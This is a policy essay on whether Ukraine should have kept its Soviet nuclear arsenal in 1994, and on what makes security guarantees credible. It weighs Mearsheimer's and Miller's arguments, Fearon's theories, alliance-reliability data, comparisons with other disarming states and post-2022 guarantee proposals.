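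In *The Breach*, Budjeryn finds from archival records that Russian designs on Ukraine's borders were what most worried Ukraine's leaders when they gave up the arsenal. Pifer's explanation that neither side foresaw the events of 2014 and 2022 is more convincing for the Americans than for the Ukrainians, unless he means that neither foresaw the scale of the attack.

Pifer told Averre that when the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans ruled out sending troops and added only that "we will do things". He attributes the lack of a plan to the Americans' confidence in Yeltsin, but his 2024 essay suggests another reason. He writes that if Ukraine had expected an invasion, it would almost certainly have demanded firmer guarantees, which the United States and Britain would have refused, and the talks would have stalled. A detailed discussion of how to respond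 to a breach could have exposed that disagreement before Ukraine gave up its warheads.

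## Whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been safer

After Russia broke its promises, many people concluded that nuclear weapons would have protected Ukraine better. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had argued this in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), before Ukraine gave up any strategic warheads. He was right about the danger from Russia, and his article is still the best-known statement of the case. Whether he was also right about the solution depends on what would have happened to Ukraine between 1993 and the Russian attacks if it had kept the weapons.

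### Mearsheimer's case

Mearsheimer first argued that Russia and Ukraine would probably become rivals, because powerful states that share a long, unprotected border often come to fear each other. The two were already quarrelling over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and the nuclear weapons themselves. About 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine, 22 percent of its population, and any mistreatment of them could start a crisis. Senior Russian officials were calling Ukraine's independence "transitional" and warning European governments not to open embassies in Kyiv.

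He expected that if Ukraine relied on conventional forces, its army would resist doggedly but eventually lose, because Russia had about three times Ukraine's population, economic output and industry. He also thought a large army would cost more than a nuclear force. To raise such an army, Ukraine's leaders might exaggerate the Russian threat and stir up nationalism, which could give Moscow a reason to intervene on behalf of Russians in Ukraine.

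Mearsheimer did not expect a Western guarantee either. Protecting West Germany had been difficult and expensive, and protecting Ukraine would be harder while NATO's forces were shrinking. Trying to protect it would also enrage Russia. He therefore considered nuclear weapons "the only reliable deterrent to Russian aggression".

He knew Russia might attack before the weapons were ready, and tried to show that such an attack would be too risky. He imagined a surprise attack that destroyed all of Ukraine's bombers and 90 percent of its 176 ballistic missiles. He considered this pessimistic, because a study of the Cold War had estimated that an all-out Soviet attack could destroy 79 percent of America's land-based missiles. Ukraine would still have 18 missiles with 128 warheads. Even if only a tenth of those warheads got through, about 13 would hit Russian cities.

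This calculation assumes that Ukraine could launch the surviving missiles. Ukraine had so many warheads that each needed only about a 1 percent chance of surviving and reaching its target. But without launch control, that chance was zero. Mearsheimer acknowledged that Ukraine supposedly could not launch the missiles, but he believed it was developing a command system of its own.

Mearsheimer's proposal also depended on Washington quietly accepting a nuclear Ukraine, staying on good terms with both Ukraine and Russia, and persuading Russia that the arsenal was defensive. He warned that American opposition would isolate Ukraine and might lead Russia to think it could destroy the weapons without lasting damage to its relations with the West. Washington did oppose a nuclear Ukraine, so by his own reasoning, keeping the weapons would have been more dangerous than if Washington had followed his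 advice.

### Miller's reply

Steven Miller of Harvard replied in the same issue of Foreign Affairs with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He called the arguments for Ukrainian nuclear weapons "not trivial or easily dismissable", but doubted that Ukraine could safely acquire the secure force those arguments required.

One of his concerns was that Ukraine would be in the most danger while it was trying to take control of the weapons. The attempt would alarm Russia from the start, but Ukraine would have no working deterrent until it succeeded.

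Miller also worried that Ukraine's nuclear force, once finished, would be vulnerable. If Russia thought it could destroy Ukraine's missiles in their silos, it would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Ukraine's leaders, expecting this, would have a reason to fire the missiles before they lost them. Strategists call this crisis instability, and it can turn a false alarm or a small clash into a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

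Mearsheimer argued that Russia could never be sure of destroying every Ukrainian warhead. He also argued that Russia could not rule out at least a few nuclear explosions on its cities even if it attacked before the arsenal was fully operational. The second argument is weaker. Moscow held the launch codes and knew the weapons better than anyone, so it might have been fairly confident that Ukraine could not yet fire them.

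### What each of them predicted correctly

| Author | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Russia and Ukraine were likely to come into conflict, perhaps over Crimea or the Russian minority | Correct |
| Mearsheimer | No state would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee | Correct in 1994 and still correct when Russia invaded in 2022 |
| Mearsheimer | Ukraine's army would resist a Russian attack but eventually lose | Wrong so far, though Ukraine has needed a great deal of foreign help |
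| Mearsheimer | Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever other states did | Wrong |
| Mearsheimer | American troops would probably not return to Europe in large numbers, even if Russia became aggressive | Partly wrong, since the United States sent about 20,000 more in 2022 |
| Mearsheimer | Russia would protest against a nuclear Ukraine but eventually accept it | Never tested |
| Miller | The transition would be dangerous and the resulting force vulnerable and unstable | Never tested |

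Mearsheimer correctly predicted conflict, but that does not show that nuclear weapons would have prevented it. Miller's warnings about the dangers of going nuclear are also compatible with what happened, because Ukraine never went nuclear.

Mearsheimer's dismissal of conventional defence now looks too strong. In 1994 Barry Posen, a strategist at MIT, worked out how Ukraine could defend itself without nuclear weapons. He thought its army could fight a delaying action in the east and then hold the country west of the Dnipro at great cost to the attacker (MIT Security Studies Program, *Barry Posen's 1994 defense concept for Ukraine*). He expected this defence to fail eventually without fuel, weapons and ammunition from abroad. Posen was right about the importance of foreign supplies, and Ukraine has held much more territory than he expected. But its conventional forces did not deter the invasion,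 and preventing a war was Mearsheimer's main aim.

### Gaining control and surviving the transition

Nuclear weapons could have prevented the 2022 invasion only if Ukraine had gained control of them, avoided a Russian attack while doing so, and maintained a nuclear force for almost thirty years. Even then, the force would have had to deter Russia.

Ukraine could probably have gained control of some of the weapons within months, or a year and a half at most, if Russia had not interfered. But Sinovets and Budjeryn find little evidence that its leaders wanted a deterrent. Kravchuk told a Dutch interviewer in 1992 that nuclear weapons were only "psychologically a deterrent factor", and thought all of them should be destroyed. Strategists would reply that deterrence works through psychology. Ukraine's chief negotiator, Borys Tarasyuk, recalled that his committee had considered keeping missiles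 with conventional warheads. Its members, who were still thinking about Chornobyl, could not accept threatening a city or a nuclear power station with them.

General Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile commander and member of parliament, was the most outspoken supporter of a deterrent. He said in April 1992 that the 46 SS-24 missiles were enough to "deter any aggressor". But he wanted Ukraine to run them jointly with Russia, apparently to deter the United States.

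If Ukraine had tried to take control of the weapons, Russia might have responded with force. Moscow had made such threats before. Blair recounts that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to warn that the army would move in unless Ukraine obeyed. In 1992, Russian officials hinted that tactical weapons still in Ukraine might be destroyed where they were.

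A full invasion in 1993 was fairly unlikely. Russia's economy was collapsing, its president was in a violent struggle with parliament, and a year later its army performed terribly against Chechnya, a much smaller opponent. Ukraine also had several hundred thousand soldiers. These facts support Mearsheimer's view that Russia would have hesitated.

But Russia had less drastic options. It could have stopped supplying gas and reactor fuel, had officers still loyal to Moscow disable equipment, or supported separatists in Crimea, where its fleet was based. Budjeryn concludes in Euromaidan Press' *Was Ukraine's nuclear disarmament a blunder?* that Ukraine would have lost Crimea, and possibly Donbas, much earlier if it had pursued a weapons programme. The surviving missiles Mearsheimer counted on would have been of little use against such pressure, even if they had worked.

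### Isolation and the cost of staying nuclear

Ukraine would also have gone without much of the Western support it received after disarming. Budjeryn writes that Western governments threatened isolation and sanctions, and might even have withdrawn diplomatic recognition. They could not easily make an exception for Ukraine, because Kazakhstan and Belarus could then have demanded the same. American officials were particularly worried about Kazakhstan, where Iran and other Middle Eastern states were showing interest in nuclear cooperation.

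In a 2025 forum with colleagues, Pifer argues that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would not have received the Western partnerships and aid it gained by disarming, or Western support for cheap loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It would have gone without this help just when it needed billions of dollars to build a nuclear fuel cycle and replace ageing warheads.

Pifer helped negotiate the deal, but Ukrainian officials made similar calculations at the time. In February 1993 the foreign ministry drew up a list of the advantages and disadvantages of becoming a nuclear state. It ranked deterrence last among the advantages, below membership of the "nuclear club" and a stronger negotiating position. One of the main disadvantages was that Russia, the United States and other nuclear powers would aim their own nuclear weapons at Ukraine. The ministry wanted to disarm,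 so its list was hardly neutral, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, Ukraine did want international recognition more than the bomb.

Pakistan and North Korea kept their nuclear programmes going despite poverty and foreign pressure. Budjeryn recalls the Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's promise that his people would "eat grass" to get a bomb if India built one. She doubts that Ukrainians would have made such sacrifices in the 1990s, because many people in the south and east thought of Russia as a kindred nation. People sustain such sacrifices more easily when they agree on who their enemy is, as Pakistanis largely did.

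A Ukrainian arsenal would also have had to survive changes of government. Viktor Yanukovych, who became president in 2010, wanted better relations with Moscow and agreed that year to give up Ukraine's remaining highly enriched uranium. In a reply to a reader of a 2014 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the blogger asked why such a president would have maintained a nuclear arsenal.

Vitaliy Kataev, a senior figure in the Soviet and then Russian arms industry, suggested leaving Ukraine to pay for its missiles until they wore out in the late 1990s, according to Euromaidan Press. By then, he expected, Ukrainians would be begging Russia and the West to take them away. If he was right, keeping the missiles would have delayed Ukraine's disarmament by a few years and left it with less to offer in exchange.

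Budjeryn writes that if Ukraine had kept some of the weapons, it would "not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". This is the main difficulty with imagining the Ukraine of 2022 with an arsenal. A nuclear Ukraine might have been poorer, had less foreign support and lost territory earlier. It might also have stayed close to Russia because it needed Russian help to maintain the weapons. Russia would then have had much less reason to invade, but Ukraine would have given up some of the independence the weapons were supposed to protect.

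### Crimea in 2014 and Kyiv in 2022

Even if Ukraine had overcome these obstacles and kept a working arsenal, it would have struggled to deter Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Unmarked Russian soldiers seized the peninsula within days of Yanukovych's flight, and thousands of Russian troops were already at the leased naval base there. Ukraine would have had no obvious moment to make a nuclear threat. Destroying a Russian city over the occupation of a regional parliament building would have been suicidal, and using a nuclear weapon in Crimea would have killed Ukrainian citizens.

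Even with nuclear weapons, Ukraine's government might not have been able to make a credible threat. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* describes how Russia quickly disrupted Ukrainian command and control with electronic warfare while holding large conventional exercises around Ukraine and a major exercise of its nuclear forces. The new head of Ukraine's navy defected a day after his appointment, and a nuclear force with such unreliable command would have frightened Ukrainians as well as everyone else.

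The 2014 post on Duck of Minerva argued that nuclear weapons were suited to deterring the kind of Russian reconquest Mearsheimer feared, but that Crimea was a more limited operation in a country with deep internal divisions. The post still argued that Russia would probably have acted less hastily against a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

Nuclear weapons might also have helped Ukraine indirectly. Ukraine did not fight for Crimea in 2014, partly because its leaders feared that fighting would bring a full invasion. If nuclear weapons had given them some protection against invasion, they might have ordered their troops to resist. The arsenal would then have made a limited war less likely to end in conquest, as India's and Pakistan's arsenals have. But it could also have encouraged both sides to fight over Crimea.

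Deterrence would have been much more likely to work against the 2022 advance on Kyiv. Russia sent well over 100,000 troops into Ukraine, and some headed straight for the capital to replace the government. Ukraine's leaders stood to lose the whole country, so they could plausibly have used nuclear weapons. Judging by Pakistan's experience with India, a working Ukrainian arsenal would probably have made Putin choose a smaller war or none.

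The main reason to doubt that nuclear weapons would have made Ukraine safer is that deterrence depends on what the attacker expects, and Putin apparently expected to win within days. On the first morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian airborne troops landed at an airport just outside Kyiv. Putin was badly wrong about Ukraine, but a leader that confident might have believed he could capture its government before it gave an order to fire.

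Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ukraine had an 80 percent chance of gaining control of the weapons, then a 70 percent chance of getting through the transition without an attack, and then a 50 percent chance of maintaining the force until 2022. If the force had a 90 percent chance of deterring the march on Kyiv, the overall chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 25 percent. If it had only a 40 percent chance of deterring the seizure of Crimea, the overall chance for 2014 would be about 11 percent. Even with a 90 percent chance at each of the four stages, the overall chance would be only about 66 percent.

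These calculations show why confidence about the last stage is not enough to conclude that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been safer, but they don't prove that disarming was safer, since it prevented neither attack. The consequences of failure also matter. Giving up the arsenal in 1999 might have left Ukraine only slightly worse off, but a war in 1993 could have ended its independence. If deterrence had failed in 2022, Ukraine might have faced Russia without most of the Western weapons and money that helped it survive, and the war could have become nuclear.

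Mearsheimer accepted a version of this last risk. He called nuclear deterrence a "Faustian bargain", in which a country makes war less likely by making it far worse if it happens. He thought this was worth it because the alternative was a reasonable chance of a terrible conventional war. Ukraine has now had that war, so he judged the alternative more realistically than people who expected Russia to keep its promises.

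### Weapons as protection without launch control

Some Ukrainian politicians thought the country could skip the first stage because they believed the weapons protected it even while Moscow controlled them. Yurii Kostenko, the environment and nuclear safety minister, led the members of parliament who wanted to slow disarmament. Sinovets and Budjeryn quote his view that nuclear weapons "perform a defensive function" for the country where they are based, even when another state controls them.

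An invader might hesitate to fight around nearly two thousand warheads, because it could not be certain who would end up with them or whether one might explode or spread radioactive material. As Ukraine's neighbor, Russia had more reason than anyone to worry about this.

Sinovets and Budjeryn think Kostenko was more likely counting on the United States. Ian Brzezinski, an American adviser to Ukraine's parliament, told visiting American scientists in 1994 that Ukrainians expected Washington to stop the fighting if Russia invaded while the weapons were still in Ukraine. Many believed the West would never have let Yugoslavia fall apart so violently if nuclear weapons had been there. This reasoning resembles Narang's catalytic posture, in which a state relies on its arsenal to make a stronger patron intervene.

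American behaviour gave the idea some support, because Washington paid far more attention to Ukraine while the weapons were there and joined negotiations it might otherwise have left to Moscow and Kyiv. But much of that attention went into getting the weapons removed. If Ukraine had refused to give them up for long enough, the United States might have come to see Ukraine as the problem. The protection would also have faded as the warheads aged.

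Kostenko wanted to keep the SS-24s only until the end of their service life, while Ukraine established itself and found other ways to protect its independence. Even after 2014 he said that the mistake had been accepting too little money and such weak security commitments, not disarmament itself. His position is easier to defend than Mearsheimer's because it requires Ukraine only to have bargained longer, not to have built a nuclear force. But the United States had repeatedly refused to promise military help, and it is unclear that a few more years would have changed this.

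Other writers go further and call disarmament a mistake. The National Interest's *Ukraine's Surrender of Its Nukes Was a Major Strategic Blunder* (2019) argues that disarmament left Kyiv with no deterrent against Moscow. *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, an article on an advocacy group's website, blames two American administrations for pressing Ukraine to give up its "only deterrent" despite a credible risk of invasion. The risk was real and American pressure was heavy, but calling the weapons a deterrent assumes that Ukraine could have used them.

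Most outside experts do not fully support the idea that Ukraine should have kept its arsenal, according to *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?*, published by AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats. Budjeryn told The Washington Times (2023) that people should not judge the 1994 decision by what they know today. She added that "the jury is still out", because Ukraine's supporters could still show that a country that disarms will not have to face an attack alone.

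### Ukrainian opinion on rearming

Ukrainian politicians were interested in Mearsheimer's argument from the start. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that after an NGO gave members of parliament Ukrainian translations of his article and Miller's, the members asked the next day for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

Ukrainian public support for nuclear weapons reached 33 percent in 1994 and 49.3 percent in the second half of 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn. In a December 2024 poll that Hoffman cites, 73 percent supported restoring them. These polls may not be strictly comparable, since keeping existing weapons is different from building new ones, but the increase is too large to explain by wording alone, and it followed Russia's attacks.

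Soon after Russia annexed Crimea, a group of centrist members of Ukraine's parliament proposed leaving the NPT, and in July 2014 a right-wing party introduced a bill to restore the country's nuclear status. Neither proposal became law. In Munich in February 2022, Zelenskyy said that if the Budapest signatories would not meet or give Ukraine security guarantees, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994. Russian officials presented this as a nuclear threat, though he had not said that Ukraine would build a bomb.

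At a European summit in Brussels on 17 October 2024, Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or membership of an effective alliance, and that NATO was the only such alliance he knew of. Later that day he explained that Ukraine was not building nuclear weapons and had chosen NATO. He said he had meant that Ukraine gave up its arsenal and received nothing comparable to NATO membership in return. In November, after press reports that Ukraine could make a crude plutonium bomb within months, its foreign ministry said it remained committed to the NPT and had no plans to acquire nuclear weapons.

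Zelenskyy raised the subject again in a February 2025 interview with the British broadcaster Piers Morgan. He asked what would protect Ukraine if NATO membership took years or decades, and suggested that its partners could give it nuclear weapons. He also mentioned missiles, foreign troops and money for a large army as alternatives. Trump's envoy for Ukraine, Keith Kellogg, soon said that Ukraine had almost no chance of getting nuclear weapons.

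Zelenskyy's statements make most sense as arguments for NATO membership or a similar guarantee. Building a bomb now would be harder in some ways than keeping the old weapons in 1993. Ukraine has no warheads or enrichment plants, it depends on Western governments that oppose proliferation, and Russia can already bomb any site it finds.

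## What makes a promise of protection credible

If Ukraine cannot realistically build a bomb, its safety after the war will depend on its own army and on what other states promise it. Much of the theory of why some promises between states hold and others fail comes from two papers by the American political scientist James Fearon.

### The commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why governments sometimes fight even though war is so costly that they should always be able to find a settlement both prefer. One reason is the commitment problem. No authority above governments enforces their agreements, so a bargain that both would like can fail when one side knows the other will later have a reason to break it and the power to do so.

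Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. War is worth 40 to each on average, so both prefer an even split, which gives them 50. Now suppose the settlement requires one state to disarm, and this raises the other's chance of winning to 80 percent. War is then worth 70 to the armed state, so it will no longer settle for 50. It can demand 70 or more, which leaves the disarmed state with 30 at most. A state that foresees this would rather fight now, for 40, than disarm.

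An outside penalty can make the agreement hold. If the armed state would lose an extra 25 by breaking it, fighting is worth only 45 to that state, and the even split holds. Any penalty above 20 is enough. States want outside guarantors because a guarantor can impose such a penalty.

Fearon applied the same reasoning to territory that affects who would win a later war. In 1939 Stalin wanted small islands in the Gulf of Finland to help protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use any concession to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked Finland.

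Ukraine lost less military strength by disarming than the example suggests, because it could not fire its missiles. It did lose the bargaining power that came from being able to withhold the warheads. Russia's recovery changed the military balance more than Ukraine's disarmament did. The Russian army performed terribly in Chechnya in the mid-1990s but seized Crimea within days in 2014, and it would probably have improved whatever Ukraine did with the warheads. The American negotiators trusted Yeltsin, but his good intentions could not bind a stronger Russia under another president.

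The exchange of reactor fuel for warheads in the 1994 bargain handled the commitment problem well. Russia delivered the fuel and Ukraine the warheads in instalments, so either could stop if the other cheated. Ukraine still had warheads to hold back during their debt dispute in May 1996. The security assurances had no such protection, because Ukraine gave up its weapons within two years but the promises had to hold indefinitely.

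### Two ways to make a promise costly

A government that would fight for another state has to distinguish itself from one that is only pretending. A verbal promise is weak evidence, because either government can make it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon describes two ways to make a promise more convincing. A government can sink costs, which means spending money in advance that it cannot get back, for example by moving troops. It can also tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer later if it breaks its promise. For example, voters may punish a leader who abandons a public pledge.

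In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because this does them little harm if nobody challenges them. Tying their hands also makes war more likely, since a leader who has made backing down painful may fight instead. The model predicts that leaders will never bluff with either kind of signal, but Fearon acknowledged that real governments don't always behave this way.

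The United States and Britain did very little of either in 1994. American money paid for dismantling missiles and for reform, not for forces that could defend Ukraine. The Clinton administration avoided a Senate vote, and the promises mostly repeated older ones. Russia's promise included no penalty for breaking it.

Ukraine had asked for stronger commitments than it received in the Budapest Memorandum. *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko 2025) quotes a Ukrainian draft treaty that would have required consultations aimed at providing assistance to Ukraine and at "the application of sanctions" to the state responsible for the threat. Soldatenko thinks the United States refused partly because it prioritized cooperation with Russia, and partly to reduce the risk that it would ever have to act, which in Fearon's terms was a reluctance to tie its hands.

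A sanctions clause in the Budapest Memorandum might not have stopped Russia from annexing Crimea. The sanctions that Western governments imposed in 2014 did limited damage to Russia's economy, and Russia kept the peninsula. To deter Russia, the threatened sanctions would have had to be much more damaging, and Putin would have had to believe that they would be imposed.

### Treaties, troops and weapons

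NATO's Article 5 is the best-known security guarantee, but it lets each ally decide how to help, as DW's *Ukraine pushes for NATO membership, but it's complicated* (2024) explains. An ally could in principle send only medical supplies.

NATO members have made the guarantee more convincing through law and military preparation. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1949 by 82 votes to 13, and in 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. These steps make it harder for the United States to abandon its commitment. The allies have also already spent money on a joint command, war plans and troops stationed in the eastern member states. An ally that ignored an attack on another member would also weaken the promise that protects it. Even so, a US president who did not want to fight could offer very little help while staying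 in the alliance, which is why Europeans still worry about who is president.

The American treaty with South Korea is also loosely worded. Each side promises to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". But the United States has long kept about 28,500 troops in the country, and a North Korean invasion would probably kill many of them. Schelling said of the small American garrison in Cold War Berlin that "bluntly, they can die", by which he meant that no president could ignore their deaths.

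Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that a small foreign force deters poorly, because an attacker may expect to win before reinforcements arrive and the deaths of a few soldiers may not make the public at home want a war. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, leaving about 500 advisers, and the North invaded a year later. In their view, foreign troops protect a country mainly when there are enough of them to slow an invasion.

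The third option is to arm the threatened state to defend itself. Once the weapons arrive, using them does not depend on a foreign leader's courage, though the army will need more ammunition and spare parts. Israel is the usual model, since it has no defence treaty with the United States but receives billions of dollars in American military aid every year. Larsen (2023) reports that before NATO's 2023 summit President Macron wanted something between Israel-style arms supplies for Ukraine and full membership.

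One objection, made in an article for CEPA, is that Israel also has an undeclared nuclear arsenal and strikes its enemies whenever it thinks it must, and that NATO may not want that in post-war Ukraine. The objection is a good one, because a state that has to protect itself has less reason to consult its friends before it fights and more reason to want nuclear weapons.

### How often allies keep their promises

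In 1980 Alan Sabrosky estimated that states honoured their alliances in war only 27 percent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues, 2000) found that states kept about 75 percent of their commitments in wars from 1816 to 1944. The estimates differ mainly because Leeds and her colleagues looked at what each treaty required. Many alliances apply only to a particular enemy or region, so an ally that stays out of another war has not broken its word.

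Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 with updated data in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*. They found that states fulfilled about 50 percent of their alliance commitments in war overall, but that the rate fell from 66 percent before 1945 to 22 percent afterwards. Most of the gap between their result and Leeds's therefore comes from the later period.

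The 22 percent figure is less alarming for Ukraine than it looks, because attackers choose which alliances to test. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would be honoured 95 percent of the time, while the other 20 are weak and would be honoured 20 percent of the time. If attackers challenge 1 percent of the firm alliances and 20 percent of the weak ones, allies will honour about a third of the alliances tested, even though the average reliability of all 100 is 80 percent. No state invaded a European NATO member during the Cold War, so NATO's most important promise hardly appears in the wartime record.

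Because of the selection problem, these percentages don't show how reliable a particular guarantee is. Leeds reported in 2003 that states are more likely to break alliance commitments when their power or political institutions have changed since they signed, a finding that is more useful for judging the 1994 deal. Russia was not Ukraine's ally, but its power and institutions both changed a great deal between 1994 and 2014.

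### Other states that disarmed

Ukraine was one of three states that received the same assurances on the same day. Comparing it with the other two, and with two states that gave up nuclear programmes in different circumstances, helps separate the effect of the promises from that of the threats these states faced.

| State | What it gave up | What it was promised | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
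| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads | Budapest assurances | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,410 strategic warheads | The same assurances | No invasion, but veiled Russian threats |
| Belarus | 81 mobile missiles and their warheads | The same assurances | Became a base for Russia's invasion and now hosts Russian nuclear weapons |
| Libya | An unfinished weapons programme | Better relations and an end to sanctions | Western air strikes in 2011 helped rebels overthrow its leader |
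| South Africa | Six finished bombs | No special security promise | No foreign attack |

Kazakhstan has avoided open conflict with Moscow by being careful. In June 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sitting beside Putin, refused to recognise the two separatist "republics" in Donbas. Within a day, Hoffman reports, the Russian member of parliament Konstantin Zatulin mentioned Kazakhstan's ethnic Russians and warned that without friendship "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine". Kazakhstan, which sends about 80 percent of its oil exports through Russia, has never publicly accused Russia of violating the memorandum. Its only formal defence guarantee comes through its membership of a military alliance led by Russia, the state it has most reason to fear.

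Belarus joined the NPT in 1993, more than a year before Ukraine, and demanded little in return for disarming. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, became much more dependent on Moscow after the disputed election of 2020 and the Western sanctions that followed. In February 2022 some of the troops attacking Kyiv crossed from Belarus. Russian tactical nuclear weapons began arriving in Belarus in 2023, and the Belarusian defence minister justified this by saying that his country's 1994 guarantees had not been fulfilled. His government regards Western sanctions as economic coercion, which the guarantees ruled out, but Russia had broken the same promises to Ukraine far more seriously.

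Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received assurances with the same wording, so the wording cannot explain why they fared so differently. Russia's aims and each government's relations with Moscow explain much more.

North Korean officials often cite Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. In 2006 Britain promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, which resembles the narrow promise of help that Ukraine received. The promise did not help Gaddafi in 2011, when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians from his army and Britain joined the bombing campaign. Rebels killed him that October.

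A nuclear-armed Gaddafi might well have deterred the air strikes. But Libya was years away from a bomb in 2003, and many of the centrifuges it had bought to enrich uranium were still in their crates. He gave up a chance of having a deterrent by 2011, and the United States might have attacked the programme before then. Western governments had not promised to tolerate whatever he did to his own people, but the air strikes still gave other dictators a reason not to disarm. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it.

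South Africa disarmed because its leaders no longer thought they needed the bomb. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, Soviet power was fading, and President F. W. de Klerk was preparing to end apartheid and his country's isolation. South Africa dismantled its bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. It had no powerful neighbour to fear, so it did not need anyone's protection. Its experience suggests that reducing the threat makes disarmament safer than any promise can, but nobody knew how to reduce the threat to a country next to Russia.

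### Whether to abandon assurances

Hoffman argues that the Budapest Memorandum's collapse should end the use of assurances to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He sees Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as three different kinds of failure, with "no success case to set against them". He wants binding treaties, and he wants the United States to refuse any future disarmament deal that lacks either a commitment equivalent to NATO's Article 5 or a timetable for joining an alliance.

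His strongest argument is that a promise without a penalty gives a determined attacker no reason to stop. This fits Fearon's theory and what happened to Ukraine. It also explains why assurances are a poor exchange for a concession that a state cannot take back.

The comparison of three states is less convincing. Hoffman counts Kazakhstan as a failure even though nobody has invaded it, because in his view its safety depends on Russian restraint. If a state counts as a failure whether or not it is invaded, no record could show that the assurances succeeded. It would be fairer to say that no evidence shows the assurances protected Kazakhstan.

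He also writes that countries that disarmed have faced "invasion, regime change, or structural insecurity", which overlooks South Africa. He says the United States invaded Iraq after UN inspectors had verified complete dismantlement, but the inspectors, who had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, were still asking for more time to finish their work.

Hoffman's remedy, insisting on a treaty commitment like NATO's Article 5, would have been hard to apply in 1994. The United States was unwilling to guarantee Ukraine's security, so this demand would probably have prevented a deal and left Ukraine with ageing warheads it could not fire. Hoffman admits that the Senate might block such treaties today.

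The remedy fits Iran and North Korea even less well, because the country they most fear is the United States. An American promise to defend them would make little sense. They need reasons to believe that Washington will not attack. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack, but the one that the American and Iranian presidents exchanged in June 2026 held for only two weeks, so the promise alone is not enough. A better deal might let Iran keep something it could restart if the other side cheated, and exchange each concession for an immediate benefit, as Ukraine did when it gave up warheads for Russian fuel.

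Hoffman is right that governments should stop offering assurances as a substitute for protection, but that doesn't mean they should stop giving assurances altogether. Most members of the NPT have no nuclear weapons to trade and no prospect of an American guarantee, and the nuclear powers give up little by pledging not to attack them with nuclear weapons. Withdrawing that pledge might worry these members more than making it reassured them.

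### What Ukraine has been offered since 2022

In the first weeks of the full-scale war, around the Istanbul talks of March 2022, Ukraine and Russia negotiated draft security guarantees. Under the drafts, Ukraine would have become neutral, and a group of states including Russia would have promised to help it if anyone attacked. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who studied the drafts, found that Russia then asked for a clause allowing the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed. That clause would have let Russia veto help for Ukraine against a Russian attack, as it can on the UN Security Council.

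In September 2022 a group led by Zelenskyy's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, and the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen published the Kyiv Security Compact. It proposed that Western governments spend decades arming Ukraine, training its soldiers and building up its defence industry. After a new attack, these governments would quickly consult and provide more help, including sanctions. The Compact did not require them to fight, because it relied mainly on Ukraine's own army to deter an attack.

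NATO was no more definite about membership. Pifer (2023) notes that at their July 2023 summit, NATO leaders said they would invite Ukraine to join "when Allies agree" and certain conditions were met, but gave no concrete plan. Before the summit, governments that wanted faster progress argued that making membership depend on Ukraine's success in the war would effectively give Putin a veto, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

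Instead, the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, decided at the summit to negotiate separate long-term agreements with Ukraine. Britain signed the first in January 2024, and Ukraine has now signed 28. Britain and the United States promise in theirs to consult Ukraine within 24 hours of a new attack and to provide weapons and other help, but they do not promise troops. The American agreement never went to the Senate, and either side can end it with six months' notice. Nine months after signing it, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. As Hoffman points out, Lithuania's agreement states that such commitments "cannot be an alternative to full NATO membership".

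The "coalition of the willing", a group of mostly European states led by France, Germany and Britain, has gone further by planning to send troops. Bundesregierung's *Joint Statement* (2026), which the leaders of those three countries and Ukraine issued on 19 November, describes a European-led force that would operate in the air, at sea and on land with American support. The guarantees could also include a legally binding commitment "to take measures to restore peace and security" after another Russian attack, subject to national procedures. About 2,800 troops have practised a deployment in Poland, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

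That force would enter Ukraine only after a ceasefire, so Russia, which rejects foreign troops there, can keep it out by continuing the war. The leaders have more control over military aid, which strengthens Ukraine now and doesn't require Russia's consent. They reaffirmed a NATO pledge of 70 billion euros in 2026 and at least as much in 2027.

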